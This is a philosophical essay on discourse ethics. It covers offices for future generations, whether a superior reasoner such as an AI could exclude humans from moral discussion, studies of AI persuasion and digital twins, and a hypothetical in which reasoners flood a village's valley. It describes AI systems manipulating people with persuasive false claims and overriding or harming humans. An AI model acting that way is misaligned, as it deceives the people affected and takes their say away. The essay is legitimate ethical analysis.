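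### Offices for people who aren't born yet

In *Karl-Otto Apel's discourse ethics as applied ethics of responsibility for ukrainian society*, Yermolenko quotes Apel's version of Kant's imperative, which offers three ways to find out whether everyone could accept a norm. We can reach a real agreement with the people concerned or with their representatives, or, failing that, carry out a thought experiment. We can't reach an agreement with people not yet born, so some governments have tried using representatives.

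Wales has one of the best-known offices of this kind. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs, and it creates a commissioner to guard that ability. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how well they take account of the long term, and make recommendations. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way of reaching the same end. They must also publish their response. The commissioner cannot veto their decisions, so the role is quite close to the one suggested earlier for a newborn's advocate, whose refusal the others have to answer but can override.

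The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan for a new stretch of the M4 motorway near Newport, which would have crossed protected wetlands. An independent inspector recommended the road after a long public inquiry. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost and the environmental damage. Howe's influence on the decision is hard to judge, since many living people also opposed the road.

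The dispute also shows that such an advocate can't settle what future people will want. Supporters of the road thought it would bring jobs and investment for years to come, so they could claim to speak for future people as well. Both sides were predicting what people in 2060 will want, and neither could check its prediction with them, whereas a newborn's advocate can at least watch the newborn.

The Act's wording helps a little because it protects people's ability to meet their own needs, so the commissioner doesn't have to know whether later generations will prefer roads or wetlands. She can ask which decision is harder to reverse. A later generation can build a road across a wetland more easily than it can restore an old wetland that a road has replaced. Habermas's limit on presumed consent works similarly for children. But keeping options open costs money, and someone must still decide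 which options are worth it.

Courts haven't given the Welsh duty much force. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let a challenge to a school closure go ahead under the Act. She described its duty as deliberately vague and aspirational, and said that it applied to a class of people rather than to individuals. Her description may also fit what we can owe to people in 2150, since the non-identity problem means we can refer to them only as a class.

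In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from government bodies, give his opinion on bills, and ask for time to prepare it, which gave him some power to delay them. Some members of the Knesset thought he interfered with their work. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't appoint a successor, and it later abolished the office. In 2008 Hungary appointed a separate parliamentary commissioner for future generations, who could investigate complaints and go to court. In 2012 the post became a deputy's position in the general ombudsman's office, with weaker powers.

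Living people hire these advocates, pay them and can dismiss them. An ordinary representative who gives way too easily loses the votes of the people she let down, whereas an advocate for future people loses her post, if at all, for pressing their claims too hard, and they cannot protest at her dismissal. Three offices are too few to prove that this happens regularly, and governments abolish agencies for many reasons. Even so, Israel's commissioner, who could slow legislation down, lost his office after one term, while the Welsh commissioner, who can only require an answer, has lasted longer.

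People born in the year of the motorway decision will be twenty-one in 2040, and they can then say whether Howe judged their interests well. Their answer will come too late to change the decision about the road, but it could change what her successors ask for. An office that wants to learn from it would have to record now what it expects future people to need and why, so that those people can see where it went wrong.

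## Whether poor arguments could cost humans their place in the discussion

Newborns, hens and people not yet born need competent adults to bring their interests into a practical discourse. This arrangement assumes that competent adults are the best arguers available. But a far more capable reasoner, perhaps an artificial one, might one day accept discourse ethics and find human contributions inadequate.

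Little has been written about whether humans would still qualify for the discussion beside a much better arguer. Writers who connect discourse ethics with AI have mostly asked other questions. *Discourse Ethics to the Test of ICTs* (Crosato, 2024) introduces a journal issue on digital technology that includes Paolo Capriati's essay about reaching an understanding with a machine. The Spanish philosopher Jesús Conill uses the ethics of cordial reason to defend a critical attitude towards AI. The distinctions and tests applied here are therefore this report's own analysis, based on what Apel and Habermas accepted.

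Suppose the reasoner proposes a norm that hospitals should offer each donated kidney to the patient ranked first by a formula with four thousand terms. The formula puts Rosa, who has waited six years, behind a man who joined the list last spring. When she asks why, the reasoner gives a justification so long and complex that no team of doctors could work through it in a lifetime.

If the reasoner calls Rosa's contribution inadequate, it might mean that her arguments are usually wrong or add nothing. It might mean that she can't follow its reasons, so her yes or no is uninformed. Or it might mean that what she does doesn't meet its standard for counting as argument.

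### Being wrong, or adding nothing

Rosa objects that older patients will lose out, and the reasoner shows that she has misread the figures. Her next objection confuses an average with a median, and the third repeats an objection the reasoner answered last week. Alexy's rules set no minimum success rate, so the others can't exclude her from the discussion for arguing badly. They can reject her bad arguments, but she may try again.

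The reasoner could complain that listening to Rosa is a waste of time. Apel wanted to include everyone who might raise a new objection, but a good enough reasoner might be able to list everything Rosa could say before she says it. Something similar has already happened in chess, where a program can usually find the move a grandmaster would suggest and identify its flaws. If the chance of a new objection were the only reason to hear her, there might be almost no reason to do so.

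Rosa knows, for instance, that she would rather stay on dialysis for a few more months than have surgery just before her grandchild is born. The reasoner might be able to infer even that. But Habermas also wanted people to see themselves as having made the norms they live under. Correctly predicting Rosa's refusal doesn't let her refuse, just as correctly predicting an election doesn't replace holding one. So she keeps her place in the discussion even if she never says anything new. She can fairly lose some influence, since the others needn't give much weight to her unsupported opinion about survival rates.

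### Being unable to follow the reasons

Under (D), the kidney norm is valid only if those affected could approve it for reasons that convince them. Neither Rosa nor the man who would get the kidney can be convinced, because they can't follow the reasons, though he may be happy with the result. The norm then seems invalid because nobody can approve it, even if it would save several hundred lives a year.

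The reasoner might reply that Rosa *could* approve the norm if she were able to follow the proof. But then the norm's validity would depend on the assent of a cleverer Rosa who doesn't exist. Rosa would need a different brain to accept this norm, just as a monkey would to accept a norm about drug trials, so the reasoner is guessing on her behalf much as a human guesses on the monkey's. If the reasoner shares Habermas's distrust of tests that one mind carries out alone, it shouldn't rely on this guess.

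A better solution is for Rosa to decide whether to trust the formula. She already takes drugs whose chemistry she doesn't understand, and Apel accepted that people need experts to work out what they owe one another. Although she can't check the formula, she can discuss a norm about using it. The norm might be that hospitals may follow the formula as long as an independent body counts the deaths each year, patients can ask for exceptions, and hospitals drop it if the results are poor. She can give reasons for and against each condition, so her agreement would be as informed as most people's agreement to anything.

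Judging the formula by its results works better for the factual part than for the rest. After five years, anyone can check whether more patients are alive. But the formula must also contain a judgment about how many extra years of life for a young man outweigh Rosa's six years of waiting, and counting survivors can't confirm that judgment. The reasoner might point to its record, say fifty earlier verdicts that people first thought unfair and later accepted. That would be some evidence, but if people accepted those verdicts because they came to understand the reasons, the record is little evidence for a verdict whose reasons they will never understand. If the reasoner can't state the trade-offs in terms that patients can discuss, the patients have good grounds to keep the formula for predicting survival and settle the trade-offs themselves.

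How much someone can follow also depends on who is explaining, so the reasoner owes Rosa the same effort to be clear that a hospital owes a disabled patient. Something far better than humans at reasoning ought to be good at explaining too, although some truths may have no short explanation.

Rosa's trouble with one formula doesn't exclude her from discussing other things, and unlike a newborn, she knows that she doesn't understand it. But if more and more norms were justified by reasons she couldn't understand, she would still be allowed to take part in the discussion and yet could discuss very little. Alexy's rules wouldn't prevent this, because nobody would have broken them.

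### Not arguing at all

Arguing is the highest of Ott's four levels of communication. The reasoner might add a fifth for itself and others of its kind, whose exchanges differ from human argument as much as human argument differs from a dolphin's whistle. It could then claim that Rosa's "because" is a sound and not a reason, and that the rule admitting competent speakers doesn't cover her.

Monti (2026) has already made a similar argument about machines in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*. Monti says that chatbots give a communicative performance without having full communicative competence. In Habermas's theory, each validity claim depends on the speaker's relation to some part of the world. Claiming that something is true requires access to the natural world, claiming that something is right requires social relations with others, and claiming to be sincere requires an inner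 life. Monti thinks that chatbots have none of these relations because they don't belong to what Habermas calls the lifeworld, the background of experience and practice that speakers share.

Monti doesn't turn this argument against humans, but the reasoner could. It might say that humans can't perceive what it perceives and have no part in its dealings with others of its kind, so their speech is a performance too. But Monti finds the performance of chatbots remarkable and still denies them competence, so by his criterion a lack of skill wouldn't disqualify Rosa. And if she and the reasoner don't share a world, they are equally strangers to each other. It would follow that the two can't hold a practical discourse together, but not that the reasoner may continue the discourse about kidneys while Rosa has to leave.

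A reasoner that learned from human writing would have an even weaker case for excluding humans. *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) calls the competence of language models "structurally derivative" because it depends on texts in which people made claims of their own. If human argument were only noise, such a reasoner would have some trouble explaining how it learned to argue. It could reply that chemists don't consult alchemists, although chemistry grew out of alchemy. But chemists say the alchemists were mistaken, and people can be mistaken only if they have made claims.

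Habermas's remarks about rival standards of rationality support this reply. In "Remarks on Discourse Ethics", he answers the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that each tradition has its own standards for what counts as a good reason. Habermas thinks that people from rival traditions can learn from each other only if their relation is symmetrical. Either side may turn out to need to revise its standards, and neither may decide in advance which side that will be. In a passage that Monti quotes from the same book, Habermas adds that the languages in which people interpret their needs must be "mutually permeable".

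The reasoner can know that Rosa falls below its standard only if it can translate her objection well enough to find the mistake, and by then it has treated the objection as an argument. Humans understand a hen's alarm call without supposing that the hen argues, but they don't call the alarm fallacious either. To treat Rosa like the hen, the reasoner would have to stop saying that she is wrong and treat whatever she says as a symptom. This would be hard to keep up after she had pointed out that the hospital's records give her the wrong blood group.

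The appeal to symmetry has a more serious weakness. Habermas was writing about human traditions, whose members can learn one another's languages. The reasoner can understand Rosa, but she may never learn to understand it. The symmetry Habermas requires would then be missing, and his answer to MacIntyre doesn't cover that case.

It is also unclear whether Habermas's theory could oblige the reasoner to argue with anyone. In the same essay, he limits his claims about what arguers must presuppose to a form of life like ours, in which nothing can replace reaching an understanding through language. He later wrote in *The Future of Human Nature* that our practices presuppose truth and freedom, but that "beyond the constituents of 'our' form of life they lack any ontological guarantee". Reasoners that settled their disputes by merging their memories would have a replacement for argument, and could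 never argue with humans without contradicting themselves by that omission. The supposition that this reasoner *accepts* discourse ethics therefore matters a great deal.

Apel's duties towards all possible partners in discourse go further, since they bind anyone who thinks with a claim to truth, and a reasoner that merges memories presumably still thinks. But a reasoner convinced that Rosa only makes noises would deny that she is a possible partner. Apel's duties would forbid it to ignore her if it accepted that she argues, but they wouldn't make it accept this.

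### Standing by threshold and standing by degree

The size of the gap in the ability to argue matters if more ability gives someone more standing, but not if everyone with enough of it has equal standing. Rawls called a property that works in the second way a range property. His example was being inside a circle, since all the points within it are equally inside, although some are nearer the edge. He thought that everyone with a minimum capacity for a sense of justice is owed equal justice, however far they exceed the minimum.

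According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most non-utilitarian philosophers think that all beings above a certain threshold have equal moral status. The entry raises the question of how a small difference at the threshold can justify a large difference in rights when large differences above it justify none. Someone might suspect that humans set the threshold to include themselves and exclude other beings.

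In a 2011 article, the political philosopher Ian Carter gave a reason to ignore the differences above the threshold. He argued that respecting people involves refusing to look inside them and measure the abilities that make them agents. Once someone has a minimum of these abilities, others should treat her as opaque, an attitude he calls "opacity respect". A receptionist shows Rosa this respect by taking her form without sizing up her intelligence. The reasoner could probably estimate her intelligence from three sentences, but it needn't act on the estimate, just as a judge who notices a defendant's accent can disregard it. Carter's answer works well if the reasoner thinks Rosa argues badly, but less well if it thinks she doesn't argue, because someone has to check whether she reaches the minimum.

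Other philosophers, including DeGrazia, have proposed that moral status should vary by degrees. According to the encyclopedia, the common-sense view allows for some degrees of status below humans but none above them. A reasoner that belonged above humans might not find this view persuasive, because it is humans who hold it.

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that any moral status is higher than a person's. *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), DeGrazia's reply to his critics, gives Buchanan's argument. A being crosses the threshold for that status by being accountable for reasons, so a being vastly better than Rosa at following reasons would also be accountable for them and would have the same status as her.

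If chimpanzees have a lower status than humans because their minds are less capable, then beings with much more capable minds than ours should have a higher status than we do. McMahan has raised this possibility. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's answer to it fails. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks that such "post-persons" are possible and that it would be wrong to create them. He adds that if a mental capacity gives a being its status, those who lack the capacity can't adequately describe it. A dog, for example, can't say what being accountable for reasons is. So our inability to say what a higher status would consist in is not evidence for or against one.

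Most of this debate is about harm. Many people think that researchers may harm a monkey to save a person, and the worry is that someone might then harm a person to save a post-person. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Douglas agrees with Agar that post-persons may be possible but not that creating them must be wrong. He argues that ordinary humans might lose some of their protection without making the distribution of protection across all beings any worse. The man who wants Rosa's kidney would make much the same point about compensation, and Rosa would be entitled to ask who would be compensated.

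The threshold view is easier to defend for a place in a practical discourse, which is a narrower matter than protection from harm. A participant has to understand a reason, accept or reject it, and act on the norms she accepts. None of this gets harder when someone better at it joins. A juror doesn't become unfit to serve because a law professor joins the jury. A fraud trial may be too complicated for any juror to follow, as the kidney formula is for any patient, but that wouldn't be a reason to abolish juries in burglary trials.

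A sliding scale also conflicts with discourse ethics. Suppose Rosa and the reasoner make the same sound objection to a rule. If objections counted in proportion to the speaker's ability, hers would count for less. Habermas holds that only the better argument should persuade participants, so the speaker's ability can't give an argument extra weight. Ability can still affect how much others trust a claim that the speaker gives no reasons for, as it already does with experts.

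### Whether humans would have to agree to their exclusion

Someone might defend humans with the theory's own principle, as follows.

1. "Only those who argue at the reasoner's level may take part" is itself a norm.
2. This norm affects humans.
3. By (D), it is valid only if everyone affected could approve it as a participant in a practical discourse.
4. Humans have good reasons to reject it, because it takes away their say in every other norm.
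5. So the norm is invalid, and a reasoner that accepts discourse ethics may not impose it.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how clever humans are. But humans have a similar norm, that only beings who can argue may take part, and nobody seeks a hen's assent to it even though it affects hens. If everyone affected by a membership rule must approve it, the human rule is invalid too. If the words "as a participant" limit the requirement to competent arguers, the reasoner can say that Rosa, like the hen, doesn't qualify.

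How well the argument works therefore depends on the reasoner's complaint about Rosa. If the reasoner claims only that she is usually wrong, it admits that she argues, so it has to answer her objection to being excluded. It also has to answer her if it claims that she can't follow its reasons, because she can follow the norm that would exclude her. That norm is one sentence long, and she can say exactly what is wrong with it. But if the reasoner denies that she argues at all, the argument assumes what the two of them disagree about.

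Some differences between Rosa and the hen don't depend on assent. A hen kept out of a discussion loses nothing she was using, as long as somebody speaks for her interests. Rosa already decides things with other people, and exclusion would stop her. She also minds being excluded and can say so, whereas the hen minds being caged. A reasoner that cared about Rosa's interests could recognise these differences without accepting that she argues. But the rules of argument don't guarantee that it would care, just as they didn't for the hens.

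If those who would exclude a being have the burden of proof, as suggested earlier for monkeys, this would also help a human whose arguments seem poor to a more capable reasoner. The reasoner would have to show someone other than itself that her objections don't count as objections. A panel of similar reasoners that all agreed would be no better a judge than the hospital committee that voted on whether monkeys count. Humans who want this protection have to accept the same burden towards other species. They can usually meet it, because animals such as hens don't ask for reasons, but they would owe an answer to a dolphin that did.

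### Assent won by a stronger persuader

The reasoner might not need to exclude anyone, because it could keep talking to Rosa until she agreed. Alexy's rules forbid coercion, but the reasoner wouldn't be threatening her. Whether her agreement would be free in the sense discourse ethics requires depends partly on how persuasion by a more capable speaker works.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models are more persuasive than expert humans in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated how far they agreed with a policy for the United Kingdom on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI model that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI model about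 something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the policies and prepared for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
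| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence.

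To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and pace. Normally it sent 294 words at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, it did exactly as well as the debaters, who by then had practised against it for two four-hour sessions. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted how far people's views moved. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the restricted one about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

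This is a mixed result for discourse ethics. Nobody forced the participants, and they could leave after two exchanges. A longer list of reasons can also be a better case, since it is more likely to include the one that answers a person's worry. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this explanation and the possibility that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, but they can't tell from their data which is right. If false claims work as well as true ones, though, people are not being moved only by the better reason.

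The result also suggests a remedy, though the researchers don't propose it: limiting the reasoner to Rosa's pace. Habermas assumes that arguers have an equal chance to speak. If the reasoner produces 294 words in under a second while Rosa needs a minute and a half to write 54, she has little chance to examine one claim before the next ten arrive. The limit would then be a way of applying Habermas's rule, like a time limit in parliament. Rosa could also have days to think, someone to check the claims, and a rival reasoner to argue the other side. These measures might not be enough. The limit brought the models of 2025 and 2026 level with good debaters, but a far more capable reasoner might choose its 54 words much better than they did.

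Another problem is the persuader's aim. The researchers gave each AI a conclusion to argue for, and nothing a participant said could change it. In Habermas's terms the AI acted strategically, though so did the canvassers. Discourse ethics asks a reasoner that proposes a norm to Rosa to give her accurate information and also to let her answer change the proposal. Monti thinks conversations with today's chatbots lack this second element, since a chatbot may convince a user but can't be convinced in return. He also worries that chatbots gradually change the language in which people understand their own needs. If Rosa learned over some months to call her six years on the list a "sunk cost", she might have no objection left, although nobody had answered her original one.

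The experiments were quite unlike a practical discourse. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and their agreement had no effect on which policies they lived under. When the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This decay doesn't show that people had agreed against their will, since people also forget arguments that convinced them for good reasons. But a norm needs people who still accept it when following it is against their interests.

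The durability of agreement matters most if the reasoner uses its skill to persuade humans to leave the discussion. It could truthfully tell them that its decisions save more lives and that meetings are tedious. If enough of them agreed, (D) might seem to make their exclusion valid. Apel would object that people may not withdraw from discourse whenever they like. A more practical objection is that nobody would have to listen to them if they later changed their minds, whereas people who are persuaded to accept the kidney formula can later complain and have the hospital drop it.

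## What humans would be owed if a more capable reasoner spoke for them

Suppose the reasoner gets its way over Rosa, and it and others of its kind settle norms among themselves, treating human speech as a symptom at best. Their norms still determine who gets a kidney and who may live where, so humans are in much the same position as the laboratory monkey. The example concerns what discourse ethics implies about humans in that position, not how a powerful system would actually behave.

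The reasoners next propose to flood a valley for a reservoir that will power their machines. Three thousand people live there, including a shepherd called Tomas, who has never dealt with a reasoner. Whether the norm wrongs him depends on which of the five accounts of standing the reasoners accept.

### What each account leaves

If only those who can currently argue have standing, the reasoners owe Tomas nothing for his own sake. They might still have duties to one another that protect him, as a man's duty to his neighbour protects the neighbour's dog. If one reasoner is fond of the valley's people, the others need its agreement before they flood the valley, and Tomas is safe as long as that reasoner remains fond of them.

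Counting beings who could become able to argue helps Tomas very little, because no amount of teaching would bring him up to the reasoners' standard. They might be able to rebuild his brain until he met it, but they could presumably do the same for one of his sheep. If they accepted this kind of potential, it would protect the arguer Tomas might become, so they could rebuild him against his will and think they had honoured his standing. Human newborns would also lose the protection their potential gives them today. A newborn counts because she will grow into an adult who argues, but by the reasoners' standard no human ever argues.

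If having language is enough to make someone one of Apel's virtual participants, Tomas is a person, and the reasoners should never have excluded him. But reasoners who treat human speech as a symptom rather than an argument will think Apel meant only beings who can argue, and will exclude Tomas.

Apel's basic norm looks more promising because it covers all human needs, but nothing in his argument would stop the reasoners from replacing "human" with the name of their own kind. The real communication community whose survival he wants to secure would then consist of reasoners. If their machines needed the reservoir, his argument for survival would count against Tomas and in favor of flooding the valley.

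Tomas does best on the account that gives standing to everyone whose interests a norm affects, because drowning would harm him whether or not he can argue. One of the reasoners would have to speak for him, and it is hard to imagine an honest advocate accepting his death for the sake of electricity. But if the others offered the valley's people better houses on higher ground, the advocate might accept without realising how much it matters to Tomas to live near his parents' graves.

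This account also doesn't say how much his interests weigh. Skirbekk wants beings represented according to their moral status, which might put humans well below reasoners. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a massive being with overlapping parts, too loosely unified to count as one individual and too unified to count as several. We might roughly count how many humans it amounts to, or treat it as one being whose interests deserve much more weight than an ordinary person's. He says of a similar case that there may be no determinate answer. If the reasoners are like this, even a fair weighing of interests might not save the valley.

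### Protection only for those the reasoner deals with

Rosa talks to a reasoner every week about her dialysis, and it knows what she is like when she is frightened. Habermas's quasi-moral responsibility would protect her fairly well because it rests on interaction. The reasoner would be responsible for her as a trustee, so it would be obliged not to torment her, neglect her or drop her when she became tedious.

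Tomas has no such relationship. The flood would be his only contact with the reasoners, and calling a flood an interaction stretches the word. Even Rosa could lose some protection if the reasoners hand the hospital over to simple programs, as the egg farmer handed his hens over to machines, because they would then deal with fewer humans and owe less. Habermas also held that this responsibility ends where humans confront animals as one species confronting another. A conflict between reasoners and humans over land and power would be a clear case of that, so the duty would help humans least when they most needed it.

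But the reasoners can't simply copy what Habermas says about animals. He gave animals a lesser kind of protection because they lack socio-personal integrity, which humans have whether or not anyone lets them argue. If a reasoner promises Rosa a kidney in March and then gives it to somebody else, she will feel betrayed as well as ill. Tomas expects an explanation when the water reaches his door, and Krebs would accept that expectation as the sign of this integrity in an animal. Tomas's identity also depends on his family and neighbours, so scattering them would damage it even if no reasoner ever spoke to him.

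The reasoners could reply that, for Habermas, people protect one another's identities through symmetrical relations of recognition, and that their own relations with humans aren't symmetrical. That is true, but the valley's people do have symmetrical relations with one another, and Habermas doesn't discuss whether an outsider has a duty not to destroy such a network. If morality exists to protect vulnerable identities, it would be odd if it bound only the people who share them. This argument protects Tomas better than anything in Habermas's remarks on animals, though it depends on reading Habermas generously.

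| Who has standing | Do humans qualify? | What the reasoners owe them | Does this rule out killing or displacing them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who can argue now | No | Nothing for their own sake | No |
| Those who could come to argue | Doubtful | Protection for the arguers they might become | Killing perhaps, displacing no |
| Apel's virtual participants | Yes if language is enough, otherwise no | A place in the discussion, or nothing | Both, unless humans could agree, or neither |
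| All whose interests a norm affects | Yes | Consideration of their interests, through an advocate | Killing in nearly all cases, displacing only without good reason |
| Those who take part in the reasoners' interactions | Only those who deal with a reasoner | Care of the kind a trustee owes | Cruelty to them, but not clearly killing, and nothing for strangers |

### Consent that the reasoner predicts

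A human advocate for a newborn largely has to guess what the child would want. A reasoner that spoke for Rosa might know her views better than she does, since she gets tired, loses track of arguments and forgets things she cares about. The wording of (D) even seems to encourage reliance on the reasoner's predictions, because the test is whether everyone affected *could* approve a norm. If the reasoner is certain that Rosa would approve, it may see no need to ask her.

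Present systems are far from predicting people's answers with certainty. Researchers build "digital twins" by giving a language model a person's earlier answers and asking it to predict her later ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that one set of twins averaged 71.7% accuracy. People don't always repeat their own answers, so this was about 88% of the accuracy of asking the same people again. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked.

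*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is less encouraging. In 19 preregistered studies, twins that drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions were only modestly more accurate than the same model without that information. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's own was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The two results are compatible, because a model can be right quite often by giving the answer that most people give. Such a model misses what distinguishes Rosa from other patients, so it has little to add as her advocate.

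Suppose the reasoner's predictions never fail. Approval still counts under (D) only if it comes from weighing reasons, and the reasoners excluded Rosa on the ground that she doesn't do this. Her predicted yes is therefore no more an approval of the kidney norm than a hen's contentment in a farmyard is an approval of farming, which was Krebs's point about animals. The reasoners can't claim that her yes helps to make the norm valid without admitting that she weighs reasons and that they should have invited her. They could still use the prediction as evidence of what would be good for her.

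A reasoner that admits humans argue should still ask for their consent, even if predicting it would be quicker, because consent does more than describe what someone wants. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) explains that consent can give others access to what would otherwise be protected, and can bind the person who gives it. A surgeon who knows for certain that Rosa will sign the form at ten may not start operating at nine. A bank cannot collect payments from her on a loan it never offered, even if she would certainly have taken it.

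Habermas's contrast between truth and rightness gives a further reason. A dam will hold or fail whether or not engineers agree that it is sound, whereas agreement to a norm "makes a constructive contribution" to its validity. A perfect prediction of what the engineers would agree on could therefore replace their agreement, since both are only evidence about the dam. But a perfect prediction that Rosa would agree to a norm couldn't replace her agreement if that agreement is part of what makes the norm valid.

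The reasoner's best argument is that (D) still requires only that people could approve the norm. If possible approval is enough, certain knowledge of it should be enough too. But the approval has to be one that people could reach by discussing the norm, and discussion can change what they want. Rosa may not know how much the six years of waiting matter to her until another patient tells her that he has waited nine. A sufficiently powerful reasoner might reply that it had worked through the whole discussion, including every patient's contribution and its effect on the rest. It would then know that the norm deserved their approval, but none of them would yet have adopted it, and they could hardly regard it as a norm they had made, since it was discussed without them.

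Rosa might also respond to the prediction itself. In his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr, Apel notes that people react to hearing predictions about themselves. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, but he was wrong partly because workers formed trade unions and governments brought in reforms. If the reasoner tells Rosa that she will accept the formula, she may refuse just to prove it wrong. It can allow for that reaction, but if she is determined to do the opposite of whatever it announces, no announcement can be correct. Keeping the prediction secret avoids this problem, but it treats her as what Apel calls a quasi-object, something to calculate and plan for. His alternative was to keep consulting people and renewing their agreement.

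### When the represented can answer back

Predicting people's views is harmless, and often useful, when those people have the final say. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, works this way. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the members of a group first write down their opinions. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system then uses the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. Members can criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

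*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, and it also discusses the objections. One critic, Volpe, argues that searching for the statement most people will endorse conflicts with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. That reading is doubtful, since Habermas writes that arguers share the goal of reaching agreement from the outset. But Volpe is right that endorsement isn't enough. People may endorse a statement because it is too vague to object to.

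Without the final stage, the same method could be used against the people it models. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient called Diego before treating him. This may spare him some painful trial and error, but it may also mean that the model accepts a treatment plan and nobody asks Diego. The paper warns that institutions may prefer simulations because real people are slower, more expensive and more likely to resist.

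Diego and Rosa differ from the other beings who need advocates. A hen can walk out of an open cage, but she can't know that anyone has spoken for her. A newborn may learn what her advocate did, but only years later. Nobody can consult the people of 2150. Advocates speak for these beings because they can't answer for themselves. Rosa can read what her advocate said in her name and tell it the same day that it was wrong. Predicted consent is therefore a reasonable substitute while she is under anaesthetic, but not once she wakes up. Her position is closest to that of the disabled woman who makes her own decisions with support.

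To contest her advocate, Rosa would first need to see what it said and why. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* holds that people must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents their contributions. If the advocate has told the other reasoners that Rosa cares more about speed than fairness, she should be able to find that claim, learn that it rests on one irritable remark in a waiting room, and correct it before the kidney goes to somebody else. If she and the advocate disagree about what she meant, the decision can't be left to the advocate, or to another reasoner that learned about people in the same way and may make the same mistakes. A group of humans would be a better judge, even if they understood the formula no better than she does.

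The advocate also shouldn't be able to dismiss an objection from the person it speaks for by saying that it predicted the objection and expects her to change her mind. It may well be right, but if predicted objections didn't count, an advocate that could predict every objection would never have to answer one.

Contesting a claim means giving reasons against it. If the reasoners have to answer Rosa's reasons, they have let her back into the discussion, at least where it concerns her. So they can't grant a full right to contest and also keep humans out. They could offer a weaker right, to refuse without persuading anybody, which even a hen can exercise by leaving a cage. Rosa could then dismiss her advocate or turn down an operation. This right would do much less for Tomas, because the reservoir doesn't concern him alone. The reasoners would have to treat his refusal either as a veto or as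 one more fact about what he dislikes, and they would probably treat it as a fact about what he dislikes.

### Whether humans could complain

Humans have flooded many valleys themselves, and the animals that lived there had no say. If people justify this by saying that animals can't argue, the reasoners can say the same about Tomas. The consistency argument is that people who accept this reasoning when it favours them can't complain when it doesn't.

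The idea is older than AI. In a private note usually dated to 1854, Abraham Lincoln wrote that anyone who claims a right to enslave people of lesser intellect must be a slave to the first man he meets whose intellect is greater than his own. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy might stand to us as people usually think we stand to animals, and if so, whether they could use us for their own ends. More recently, Vox's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who says people calm themselves about intelligent machines by deciding that the ability to feel is what really makes humans special. The article replies that other animals share much of this ability. Since hens can feel too, people who can no longer rely on intelligence to set themselves apart can't simply rely on feeling instead.

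Lincoln's argument works best against people who think that standing increases with ability. A defender of discourse ethics can reply that standing depends on a threshold, with humans above it and hens below. The reply is good if Rosa's arguments really are arguments, but it doesn't help if we accept the reasoners' verdict on her.

A better reply is that people who treat others badly can still be wronged. If a neighbour beats a man who beats his dog, the man may be in no position to complain, but the neighbour has still done wrong. The philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished between whether a criticism is sound and whether a particular critic is entitled to make it. The consistency argument may show that someone who defends cages isn't entitled to complain, but it doesn't show that the reasoners may drown him. Many people in the valley, including vegetarians and two-year-olds, never defended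 cages, and the reservoir would flood their houses too.

Others would reject the demand for a shared criterion. *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, a forum post about whether AI systems should have rights, argues that an AI may have some human-like properties and still not be entitled to human treatment, because it isn't human. Someone who thinks this can treat hens and humans differently without contradicting herself. But the reasoners could equally be biased towards reasoners, so although her view gives her a reason to defend the valley, it doesn't give them a reason they would have to accept for leaving it alone.

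The remaining reply is to give up the principle and tell the reasoners that Tomas's fear and his wish to go on living count, whatever they think of his arguments. Someone who gives this reply would have to accept that a hen's fear counts too, and change what she buys. She needn't treat the two alike, since Tomas has plans, friends and a language to lose, and a hen has much less. But she should be careful with this comparison, because the reasoners may be able to show that they have more to lose than Tomas does.
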